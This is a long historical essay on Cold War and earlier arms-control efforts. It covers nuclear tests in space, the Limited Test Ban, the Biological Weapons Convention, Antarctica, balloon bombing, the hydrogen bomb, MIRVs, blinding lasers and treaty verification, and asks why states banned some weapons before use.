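In 1958 James Van Allen discovered that the Earth's magnetic field traps electrons, which are charged particles, in zones now called the Van Allen belts. At about the same time Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, suggested that a nuclear explosion in space would add more electrons, perhaps enough to disable Soviet missiles. The US Navy secretly tested the idea that year with three small bombs, and the electrons stayed trapped as he had predicted. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, the science adviser James Killian then told President Eisenhower that such electrons might damage equipment in space and make the region temporarily lethal to people.

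The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in space anyway. Starfish Prime, detonated on 9 July 1962 about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific, had a yield of 1.4 megatons, hundreds of times that of the 1958 bombs. National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* recounts that Kennedy had joked to reporters in May that, according to Van Allen, the test would not affect the belt, but it did.

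In Hawaii, about 900 miles away, people watched the sky turn green, then pink, then deep red. Hundreds of streetlamps went out and burglar alarms rang. The explosion did worse damage in orbit. *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015) reports that it multiplied the electrons in the inner radiation belt by several orders of magnitude, and that some of them stayed there for years. The electrons wore out satellites' solar cells, and seven satellites failed within months. Only about two dozen had been working at the time, according to The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime*.

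Telstar, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test, was the first to fail. It had received about 100 times as much radiation from the bomb as expected. The explosion also damaged a Soviet satellite and Britain's first, Ariel 1. Lord Hailsham, the British science minister, told the prime minister that Ariel was "badly wounded in his solar paddles" but had not failed completely.

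Protests against the American test series had begun in April, when 3,000 people demonstrated in Tokyo. Police arrested more than 300 protesters at the US embassy in London. Over 700 British scientists asked governments to discuss experiments in space openly with researchers whose work they might harm. The cosmonaut Gherman Titov accused the United States of sabotage in outer space, although the Soviet Union had exploded two small bombs there the previous autumn. It exploded larger ones later that year, in October, and one of them started a fire that destroyed a power station in Kazakhstan.

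Less than a month after Starfish Prime, Kennedy discussed the remaining tests with his advisers in secret. He had promised to land Americans on the Moon, and asked whether more explosions might "make a lunar journey prohibitive". He wanted no test that might interfere with the next astronaut's flight, and asked which tests could be dropped. He also saw little point in warning the Russians about electrons in orbit and then adding more. According to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*, the later American high-altitude tests were much smaller because of what had happened.

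The damage to satellites therefore changed American behaviour as Killian's warning had not. It also encouraged the Air Force, because the test had shown that a nuclear explosion could destroy satellites. The Air Force used the results to argue for the anti-satellite weapon to which Kennedy gave top priority the following year.

The Starfish Prime test had much less to do with the ban on bombs in orbit than with the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy's officials were already studying the orbital ban when the test took place, and a bomb on a satellite would not have added radiation to the belts unless someone set it off.

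### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963, which allows nuclear tests only underground, came after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out hundreds of tests. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 alone.

The harm was also well known. In 1954 a 15-megaton American nuclear test at Bikini Atoll dropped radioactive dust, or fallout, on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Radiation contributed to one crew member's death. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

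Even so, governments took nine years after the Lucky Dragon incident to agree on a treaty. They suspended tests in late 1958 while they negotiated, but in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States soon followed. Military leaders and weapons designers in both countries wanted to continue. The superpowers also could not agree on how to check a ban on underground tests, which are easy to mistake for earthquakes.

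The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the talks more urgent by bringing both governments close to nuclear war, but it did not settle the dispute over inspections. Khrushchev would accept two or three a year. American officials wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy would have considered five. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. For more than six months after the crisis, he also rejected any treaty that left out underground tests.

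The talks succeeded in the summer of 1963, once both sides were willing to leave out underground tests. By then each had further reasons to sign. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to hinder China. Khrushchev had quarrelled with China and worried about West Germany getting the bomb. Burr and Montford call the treaty a success for public health, because it ended the superpowers' tests in the atmosphere, but also a failure, because it made underground tests routine. The public had been angry mainly about fallout, and the treaty dealt with that but did little to limit weapons development.

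Negotiators had agreed in outline to forbid nuclear tests in space by the spring of 1960, two years before Starfish Prime, so that explosion was not why the test ban treaty covered space either. Buono still thinks the damage it did in orbit figured prominently in the Kennedy administration's support for the ban. The secret discussion of 1962 is consistent with this, though the record of it shows only that Kennedy wanted fewer tests, not that he wanted a treaty.

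The Cuban missile crisis can't explain the American decision to support a separate ban on bombs in orbit, because Kennedy approved the proposal on 2 October 1962, two weeks before he learned of the missiles in Cuba. The crisis may help to explain why the Soviet Union changed its mind the following year, though Soviet spy satellites had also become useful by then.

The Cuban missile crisis strengthened both the case for a ban and the case for new weapons in Washington. State Department planners revived the proposal for a ban in a paper on what to negotiate with the Soviet Union after the crisis. Military officials concluded that the United States needed insurance against Soviet weapons in space.

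### Gas, germs and dead sheep

Of the three treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention followed the longest history of actual harm, though much of that harm came from chemical weapons. In the First World War, poison gas killed about 90,000 people and injured roughly a million more. Governments responded with the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Poland suggested adding germ weapons to its ban on gas, and the other delegations agreed. Germ warfare had so far been limited to sabotage, such as German agents infecting horses and mules. The first ban on using germ weapons therefore came early, but as an addition to a ban on gas, which had already caused a catastrophe.

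Japan then used germs on a much larger scale. From 1940 its aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities, including Ningbo and Changde, and in 1942 its soldiers contaminated wells and food. Unit 731, the army organisation behind much of this, also killed prisoners in experiments. Estimates of the deaths in China range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The Biological Weapons Convention came before any germ war between great powers, but about thirty years after the attack on Ningbo.

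These attacks had little influence on Nixon's decision in 1969. After the war, American officials protected the Japanese scientists from prosecution in exchange for their data. When the Soviet Union tried some members of the programme in 1949, the United States dismissed the trial as propaganda. Few Americans knew about the attacks twenty years later, so they could not create much public pressure. Officials argued to Nixon mainly that the weapons had little military use.

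Two recent accidents had more effect, although both involved chemical weapons called nerve agents, which stop the body from controlling its muscles. In March 1968 an aircraft sprayed the nerve agent VX during a test at Dugway in Utah. Over the following days thousands of sheep grazing nearby died. The Army compensated their owner without fully accepting responsibility. In July 1969 another nerve agent, sarin, leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, and about two dozen people needed medical observation or treatment. Nobody died, but the leak revealed that the United States was keeping nerve gas on the island.

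The Dugway accident contributed to the criticism that led Laird to request a review. The Okinawa leak happened after that request, but a month before he accepted the restrictions from Congress. Critics and officials treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject, so accidents with nerve gas also brought scrutiny to germ weapons, although Nixon ultimately kept the nerve gas.

### Warning shots in Antarctica

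The armed incidents in Antarctica arose from the rival claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile. Histories sometimes confuse their dates. A naval confrontation in 1948 seems to have passed without shooting, although *Antarctica made a military-free continent* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) dates an Argentine attack on British troops to that year. According to Keesing's Record of World Events' *Argentine and Chilean Claims to British Antarctica* (1948), Argentina sent two cruisers and six destroyers south in February, and Britain sent a cruiser from South Africa. The British ship reached the Falkland Islands after the Argentine squadron had left for home.

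To avoid a repetition, the three governments told one another in January 1949 that they saw no need to send warships south of 60 degrees that season, apart from routine movements. In the statement, reprinted in *Territorial Claims in the Antarctic* (1949), they said they wanted to avoid "any misunderstanding" that might damage their friendly relations. They renewed it every year until the Antarctic Treaty, which uses the same line of latitude, took effect in 1961.

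Shots were fired at Hope Bay on 1 February 1952, when a British survey ship was landing civilians to reopen a base and an Argentine party forced them back on board. The British government's statement to Parliament, in Hansard (1952), did not mention gunfire, but an archive catalogue at the University of Tasmania lists an official report of shots fired over the expedition. History Today's *A Cold War* recounts that the governor of the Falkland Islands telegraphed London that this was presumably "an act of war". Argentina quickly explained that its commander had made a mistake. The governor then went to Hope Bay in a frigate, and the British reopened the base without trouble.

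A year later Britain used force itself. On 15 February 1953 a British party dismantled huts that Argentina and Chile had put up beside a British base on Deception Island. According to The Independent's *Churchill sent frigate to foil 'invasion' of Falkland Islands by two Argentinians*, 32 marines landed and found a navy sergeant and a corporal, who were happy to be sent home. Hansard (1953) records Viscount Samuel's argument that Britain had to act or it might lose its rights "by default", a risk that Article IV of the treaty later removed.

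None of these clashes killed anyone, but all three countries were friends of the United States, so it had good reason to want the quarrel settled. The incidents help to explain why the treaty froze claims, but they are less useful for explaining why it banned weapons. The last of them came five years before the United States invited other governments to negotiate, and by then American officials were talking mainly about Soviet bases.

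At the March 1958 meeting that settled American policy, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he was concerned about military uses of Antarctica over the next twenty years or more, rather than in the immediate future. He compared the continent to Alaska, which few people had thought valuable when the United States bought it. Musto, however, found that officials feared Soviet nuclear weapons might arrive soon, so perhaps he and they disagreed about the timing. Still, Dulles was clearly arguing from a danger that had not yet appeared, which makes his remarks some of the best evidence of foresight in any of the three cases.

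### Cause or occasion?

| Case | What had happened | What people only feared | What mainly moved the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Nuclear tests had damaged satellites | Attacks on cities from orbit | Spy satellites, reputation and fear of an arms race |
| Biological weapons | Gas warfare, Japanese germ attacks, accidents with nerve gas | Uncontrollable epidemics, germ war between great powers | Low military utility, after accidents had helped prompt a review |
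| Antarctica | Warning shots, arrests and rival bases | Soviet missiles or military bases | Keeping Soviet forces out and freezing claims |

The feared disaster had not happened in any of the three cases, so the treaties show that states can act before the worst occurs. But smaller accidents and related horrors had happened, and they were part of the reason states acted. They mattered most for biological weapons, where they helped prompt the review, and least for bombs in orbit.

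This weakens the idea that foresight alone is enough. Killian's warning did not prevent Starfish Prime, and Kennedy looked for tests to cancel after satellites had begun to fail. Harm did not guarantee quick action either, since the test ban came nine years after the contamination of the Lucky Dragon.

A sceptic could reply that these events only hastened decisions governments already favoured, and the dates give this a good deal of support. The draft test ban covered space before Starfish Prime, Kennedy had approved the ban on bombs in orbit before the Cuban crisis, and Laird had asked for his review before the Okinawa leak. As a new president, Nixon might also have re-examined germ weapons without any accidents.

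But governments can favour a measure for years without adopting it, and may lose the chance. Both superpowers officially favoured a test ban in 1961, when their pause in testing collapsed. The sceptic's reading is least convincing for biological weapons. Germs had always been slow to act and hard to control, so these faults cannot explain why the United States gave them up in 1969 rather than 1959. Laird might eventually have questioned the programme without the dead sheep at Dugway, although earlier defence secretaries could have raised the same objections but instead kept it going.

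## Early bans that lapsed and foreseen weapons that were built

The agreements on Antarctica, orbit and biological weapons all succeeded, but three successes cannot show what makes restraint possible, because the conditions they share may be just as common among failures. A fairer test includes weapons that governments foresaw but did not stop, such as bombing from balloons, the hydrogen bomb and missiles with several warheads. The ban on blinding lasers is another success, from a different period and without Cold War bargaining. The sample is small because governments have seldom tried to regulate a weapon before its use.

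### Bombs from balloons, 1899 and 1907

Russia proposed that the first Hague peace conference, in 1899, ban dropping explosives from balloons. Nobody could yet steer a balloon reliably. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) reports that when Austria attacked Venice with explosive balloons in 1849, some drifted back and blew up over the Austrian forces. A conference subcommittee voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban.

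A week later Captain William Crozier, an American delegate who had voted for the permanent ban, proposed a five-year ban instead. Hull (1908) reprints his argument in *The Two Hague Conferences*. Crozier thought it was right to forbid existing balloons, which dropped their bombs "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But he argued that a better balloon might one day strike at the decisive point of a battle, end the fighting sooner and spare people elsewhere, and that delegates didn't know enough to ban such a machine permanently. France and Britain supported him, a Russian attempt to get ten years failed, and the conference agreed on five.

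The ban applied only in wars between parties to the declaration, according to the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Britain never joined, according to the list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. The ban expired on 4 September 1905.

By the time the second Hague conference met in 1907, engineers had built steerable airships. Delegates heard that a German airship had reached thirty miles an hour, and that the French prime minister and war minister had flown around Paris for two hours in another airship, *La Patrie*. Belgium proposed renewing the ban on bombing from the air. An Austro-Hungarian delegate argued that this was a good moment to regulate such bombing because it was "not indispensable". An Italian delegate replied that nobody could halt scientific progress,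 and that armies would arm balloons just as they would soon arm motor cars.

On 17 August the conference voted 29 to 8 for renewal, with seven abstentions. But France, then the leading air power, voted against, as did Germany and Russia. Japan abstained, explaining that it saw little use in binding itself towards some countries when the others would still oblige it to study air warfare. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907), Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the new declaration. Neither had much of a military air programme. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane over Libya in November 1911, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

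Low military utility explains both votes well. Mostly the same governments considered nearly the same rule in 1899 and 1907, and the main change was how useful they expected the weapon to be. The absence of a stake explains the votes about equally well, since France and Germany had airships to defend by 1907 and nobody did in 1899. A ban would have brought at least as much humanitarian benefit in 1907, when aircraft could do more harm, but that did not persuade the leading air powers.

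The 1907 ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force. The US War Department announced in May 1942 that it would not observe the ban. In April 2026 Ted Richard, the military lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute's article, advised the United States to withdraw formally because Ukraine had begun sending cheap armed balloons deep into Russia and the United States might want to use something similar. Few people had thought about the ban for decades, and it became an obstacle again only when balloons started to look useful.

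### Why Britain changed sides

Britain's behaviour at The Hague shows that a state may support a ban on a useful weapon. According to *A matter of time* (Percy and Renic, 2025), a study of early bans, Lord Wolseley urged the British forces in 1899 to explore dropping bombs from balloons, because better weapons could make up for a small army. Britain refused to ratify that year's ban. By 1907 it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, and it supported renewing the ban.

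Keefer (2016), in *The Second Hague Peace Conference*, finds that the British Foreign Office deliberately used humanitarian arguments as cover for its strategic motives. Lord Reay asked the conference what its rules for war on land would achieve if states opened "a new field more terrible perhaps than all the others". Keefer remarks that Reay was fortunate nobody noticed Britain was the only great power that had not joined the earlier ban.

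So Britain supported the ban because it thought bombing from the air would mainly be useful to other countries. Countries that expect a weapon to be useful may therefore support a ban as well as oppose one. In 1907 the supporters could not do much with their majority, because the countries they wanted to restrain were free not to sign. For the same reason, it mattered a great deal in 1969 that germ weapons had little value to the United States, which was one of the countries a treaty most needed to bind.

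### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones. It can release far more energy than an atomic bomb alone. American physicists had discussed the idea during the Second World War and called it the "Super". They still had no workable design in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and ended the American monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, then asked its scientific advisers whether it should start an all-out effort to build the Super.

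The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. It heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They recommended making more atomic bombs, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. They gave a determined hydrogen bomb programme a better than even chance of success within five years. They wrote in their joint report that once scientists had found a way to set the bomb off, only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power.

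Six members of the General Advisory Committee signed an annex drafted by James Conant, the president of Harvard. In the version in Oppenheimer (1949), *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, they wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" the hydrogen bomb could bring. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway and used it, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs.

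The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to tell the world that developing it would be wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

Three of the commission's five members opposed going ahead. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent President Harry Truman the commissioners' views and told him in a covering letter that they had not given copies to the secretaries of state or defence (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). The argument soon became public. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* describes a long New York Times article on 18 January 1950 and a statement eleven days later by Senator Tom Connally, chairman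 of the foreign relations committee, who thought the bomb would help to keep the peace. The Joint Chiefs told the government that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to.

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He presented this as part of his duty to defend the country (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. It yielded about ten megatons, some 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later and a much more powerful type in 1955.

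This case is a serious problem for the idea that states agree most easily before anyone has a stake. In October 1949 there was no hydrogen bomb design, factory, stockpile or military unit for a ban to threaten. Some scientists, above all Edward Teller, badly wanted to build the bomb, and the weapons laboratories stood to gain from it, but the Navy had more invested in Antarctica in 1958 than anyone had in the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Restraint also offered other gains, including a chance to avoid a new arms race, but Truman still went ahead with the bomb.

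Low utility also seems at first not to explain why the United States gave up germ weapons but built the hydrogen bomb. Advisers had argued that the bomb would add little to what the country could already do, and officials said almost the same about germ weapons twenty years later. Lee DuBridge made the argument both times, as a signer of Conant's annex in 1949 and as the science adviser who urged Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969. He prevailed over the Joint Chiefs only the second time.

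The results differed for at least two reasons. The Joint Chiefs insisted on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, but in 1969 they soon admitted that they cared less about germs than about gas. The United States also had weapons stronger than germs to fall back on in 1969. If only the Soviet Union had had hydrogen bombs, the United States would have had no stronger weapon, and its leaders would have had to trust the advisers' claim that many smaller bombs were as good.

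Herbert York, a physicist who later ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers were basically right. If he was right, the hydrogen bomb was worth less in 1950 than Truman and the Joint Chiefs believed. But the decision to build it rested on their belief, which depended more on what a rival might do with the bomb than on any plan of their own for using it.

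### Missiles with several warheads, 1968–1972

In the 1960s American engineers worked out how to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The technology is called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The official reason was that more warheads would overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building. MIRVs were also a cheap way to threaten more targets without buying more missiles.

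Before the first MIRVs entered service, critics warned that these weapons would make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys only 500 silos and has nothing left. If each missile carries three, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos using about 667 missiles, and still has 333 in reserve. Both countries then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, and each knows that the other does.

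The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968. Talks on limiting strategic weapons began in November 1969, before the Soviet Union had tested a MIRV. Republican senator Edward Brooke campaigned for a halt to the tests. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a broader resolution asking Nixon to propose an immediate freeze on new strategic weapons.

That month both governments offered to ban MIRVs, on terms the other was almost certain to refuse. The American offer would have banned testing, after the United States had done much of its own, and would have required inspections of Soviet missile sites. The Soviet offer included no inspections and would have banned production and deployment but allowed tests, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. Neither government worked hard to find a compromise. In June the first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, entered service.

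The May 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side but not warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs the following year and soon put them on missiles larger than the American ones, which led many people in Washington to fear for the Minuteman silos. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs in 1969 and 1970. A 1993 treaty would have removed them from land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

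MIRVs are strong evidence against the view that other gains are enough to produce restraint. A ban would have made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer, the reasons for it were public, and most senators wanted some kind of freeze. The low-utility explanation fits the failure, because the armed forces thought MIRVs were very useful. But existing stakes probably mattered too. On the day the superpowers froze their launchers, they also signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. That treaty removed the official reason for MIRVs, but the American programme continued. By then it had tested missiles, contracts and a lead over the Soviet Union, and no negotiator wanted to give up that lead without getting something in return.

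Timing might therefore have made a difference. A ban on testing before August 1968 would have stopped both countries at the same point, and each could have watched for the other's tests from a distance. The Pentagon already expected a great deal from the weapon, so we can't know whether it would have accepted a ban.

### Blinding lasers, 1986–1995

By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and it was clear that lasers could also blind soldiers. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland drafted a resolution for an international Red Cross conference, saying that weapons designed to blind people would cause unnecessary suffering and so violate the laws of war. They also raised the subject at the United Nations. Most governments were not interested because they thought such weapons were science fiction.

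The ICRC persisted, holding meetings of experts and publishing a pamphlet in 1994 that compared blinding lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Human Rights Watch and organisations for blind people joined the campaign. Early in 1995 manufacturers advertised two types of laser that armies could use against people's eyes, which made it harder to dismiss such weapons as science fiction. The US Department of Defense, which had opposed a ban, changed its position and cancelled an American programme shortly before the negotiations resumed.

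States adopted a protocol against blinding lasers in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and it had 110 parties by July 2024, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law. The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover blindness that other military lasers cause by accident, or the use of lasers against optical equipment such as gun sights.

This result is consistent with blinding lasers having had little military value. Blinding a soldier takes him out of the fight, but so does wounding him, and armies already had many ways to do that. The evidence for this explanation is thinner than it is for germ weapons, where officials wrote down their doubts before the president decided. Much of the evidence that states saw little value in blinding lasers comes from later accounts of the ban, and the American programme and the advertisements suggest that somebody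 expected the lasers to be useful.

Military interests also played some part, because a narrow ban protected the lasers that armies valued most, much as the ban on bombs in orbit helped to protect spy satellites. The Pentagon insisted on separating these lasers from the banned ones, and it would probably not have accepted a treaty that put its range-finders and guided bombs in doubt.

The history of blinding lasers suggests that a ban is not always easier to get if it is proposed earlier. Governments had less of a stake in these weapons in 1986 than in 1995, but in 1986 they ignored the proposal to ban them. Renic (2019), in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, concludes that the best time to seek a ban is when a weapon is almost ready for battle, because governments do not take the danger seriously before then and have too much to lose afterwards.

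Bombing from the air was at about that stage in 1907, but the prospect of it had the opposite effect. Delegates who had been willing to ban bombing from clumsy balloons became more cautious about a ban once they had seen airships fly. When a weapon is nearly ready, both its opponents and the officers who want it find it easier to win attention. Renic's advice is therefore probably sound for weapons that armies can do without, but poor for those they are eager to have.

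### What makes an early ban easier

Percy and Renic compare explosive bullets, which nineteen states renounced in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, with blinding lasers and aerial bombing. They conclude that an early ban has the best chance when governments expect little military benefit from a weapon and can see that it seriously conflicts with existing moral or legal rules.

The second condition is harder to meet before a weapon has hurt anyone. At The Hague in 1899, the American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to support a ban on gas shells because nobody had developed them, so nobody could show that they were inhumane. Campaigners can instead compare a new weapon to one that people already condemn, as the ICRC did with lasers and gas. In the debate on the Super, Fermi and Rabi could have pointed to Hiroshima, but most Americans did not condemn the atomic bomb, and their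 government was building more.

Percy and Renic also argue that an early rule can be worth having even if it fails, because lawyers and diplomats build on it later. Bullets are their best example. In the 1890s Britain began making the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded inside the body instead of exploding. The dum-dum did not break the St Petersburg Declaration, but British ministers struggled to explain why it did not break the declaration's spirit. Most states banned expanding bullets in 1899, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907, although some of its officers still wanted to use them.

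Their case for the balloon declarations is weaker. They trace a line from 1899 to draft rules on air warfare in 1923, which no government adopted, and then to 1963, when a Tokyo court treated those rules as binding custom in a judgment on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States finally agreed on detailed rules for bombing targets on land in 1977. The earlier efforts may well have helped the lawyers who wrote the 1977 rules, but by then air raids had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Very few rules would count as failures if a rule were useful whenever a better one followed within eighty years. Percy and Renic themselves say that regulation of bombing fell tragically short for most of the century.

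### How well military utility sorts the cases

The table compares the conditions before each decision. The "other gains" are those that a ban offered, whether or not governments cared about them.

| Case | Expected military utility | Existing stake | Other gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, 1899 | Low | None | Fewer civilian deaths | Banned for five years |
| Balloons and aircraft, 1907 | High for the leading air powers | New airships | Fewer civilian deaths | Leading air powers refused |
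| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Disputed | Very small | A chance to avoid an arms race | Built |
| MIRVs, 1970–1972 | High | Large in the United States | Less reason to strike first | Built |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Apparently low | Small | Protection for other lasers | Banned |

Military utility explains these cases better than either alternative. States accepted bans when they expected little from the weapon, and the most important states refused when they expected a lot. The three Cold War treaties fit this pattern. The absence of a stake in the weapon wrongly predicts restraint over the hydrogen bomb and cannot explain why Nixon closed a working germ warfare programme. Other gains from agreement were available in every case, including all the failures, so they cannot explain why only some efforts succeeded.

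The result is not surprising, given Morton Royse's remark in 1928, quoted by Percy and Renic, that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". It would be circular, though, to conclude that a weapon must have been useless because governments gave it up. Evidence from before governments gave the weapon up avoids this problem, and it exists for germ weapons, orbital weapons and the balloons of 1899.

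The hydrogen bomb remains the hardest case, because informed people disagreed about its value and the president sided with those who rated it highly. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's list of conditions, summarised by the American think tank CNAS (2022), helps to explain why. Besides a weapon's usefulness, she considers whether it is the only means of achieving certain goals. Germ weapons were not, since nuclear weapons could serve the same goals, and neither were blinding lasers. But a government that feared being the only superpower without hydrogen bombs could not be sure that anything else would meet its needs.

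A weapon's utility also explains little about when states ban it or on what terms. Blinding lasers were probably no more useful in 1986 than in 1995, and it took advertisements and a campaign to get governments to act. States renounced explosive bullets even though the bullets had some military value. But the St Petersburg Declaration applied only to wars between its parties, all of them European. Britain had insisted on this limit, which let it keep the right to use explosive bullets in its empire while giving them up against armies that could fire them back.

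## Do bans hold without inspection?

A government that signs a ban needs some way to find out whether the others are cheating. The Antarctic Treaty lets it send inspectors anywhere in Antarctica. The Outer Space Treaty lets it arrange visits to bases on the Moon but gives it no right to examine satellites in orbit. The Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. Governments accepted the strictest inspections where they had the least to hide and probably the least reason to cheat, so these treaties are weak evidence that inspection keeps governments honest.

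*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) classified 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. The strongest type of oversight allows an independent body to confirm what governments report. States made 17 new agreements with this type in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

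### Antarctica: any place, at any time

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets each of the 29 parties that make decisions about the continent appoint observers, who may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. Observers may enter any station and examine its equipment, board ships and aircraft at the places where they load or unload, and survey the continent from the air. Governments must tell one another in advance about expeditions, stations and any soldiers or military equipment they send to support research.

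The Soviet Union accepted the Antarctic Treaty's inspection rules while resisting inspections at home. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) calls this a breakthrough that helped later negotiators. Accepting the rules also carried little risk for the Soviet Union, since a visitor to one of its polar stations would learn nothing about its missiles.

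In practice, inspectors usually announce their visits, mainly for safety. Ships and aircraft are expensive and the weather often interferes, so inspectors rarely visit many stations and have never visited some. The Australian Antarctic Program records that nobody had inspected Russia's Soyuz Station until Australian observers arrived in January 2010. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts 11 on-site inspections in 2019–20, some of them at protected areas rather than stations.

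No inspection under the Antarctic Treaty has found a military base or a weapons test. The inspections may not be the reason, since no government seems to have wanted a base badly enough to break the treaty. But occasional visits are probably enough to discourage a government from setting up an ordinary base, which would take years to build and need regular supplies by sea or air.

Inspections are less useful for satellite ground stations, because an inspector may not be able to find out whether armed forces also receive the data. Press and McGee suggest fuller and faster reporting and more inspection from the air, which would also help countries that can't afford an expedition, but neither measure would show who receives a station's data.

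### Why nobody inspects satellites

Nobody has used the Outer Space Treaty's right to visit bases on the Moon, because nobody has built one. A country may also ask to observe another's space launches, but Porteous notes that this depends on a voluntary agreement between the two.

Neither superpower proposed a similar right to examine satellites, because both had spy satellites to protect. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

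American officials argued that they could still inspect a suspicious satellite from nearby. They reasoned that looking at it would not harmfully interfere with a peaceful activity, and that a bomb in orbit would not be peaceful anyway. But the United States had little equipment to do so. In September 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared to tell the National Security Council that the country could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. In a memo the following February, the Pentagon was confident that the country could detect launches and track satellites, but admitted that a disguised warhead might be impossible to identify.

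The Pentagon had planned an interceptor, Program 922, that would fly close to satellites and might carry detectors for nuclear material. The program lost its funding during the Vietnam War and never flew a test. When asked how it might inspect a satellite, NASA warned that the owner could have booby-trapped it.

A government paper of December 1966 gave the reasoning behind Vance's assurance to the Senate that the few bombs the Soviet Union could hide in orbit would not be a serious threat. One bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance, but a useful force would need many satellites and a large ground organisation, which would be extremely difficult to conceal. The United States therefore only had to discover any such programme before it gave the Soviet Union an advantage.

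This was a good argument about the weapon Vance had in mind, because a few bombs could not destroy the American missiles, submarines and bombers that would retaliate. The bombers alone had about 40 bases in the United States. But the argument depended on an attacker needing many weapons to achieve anything, which is not true of every use of a nuclear weapon in space.

### The Soviet tests of 1965–1971

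On 25 January 1967, two days before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature, the Soviet Union conducted its first fully successful test of FOBS, a missile designed to come down before completing an orbit. *The Province of All Mankind* dates the start of the tests to December 1965 at the latest.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, announced the tests on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, LBJ Library, 1967). He explained that an ordinary intercontinental missile rises about 800 miles before falling towards its target, while the new one would enter an orbit only about 100 miles up. Defenders could not tell where it was going until it began its descent, about 500 miles and three minutes from the target.

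The missile flew so low that it could escape some American radars. It could also approach over Antarctica, while the main radars faced north. McNamara thought the Soviet Union wanted to destroy American bombers before they could take off. But the missile carried a smaller warhead than an ordinary missile of the same size and was much less accurate. The United States had considered building such a weapon years earlier and decided against it. It was also introducing radars that would restore about 15 minutes' warning.

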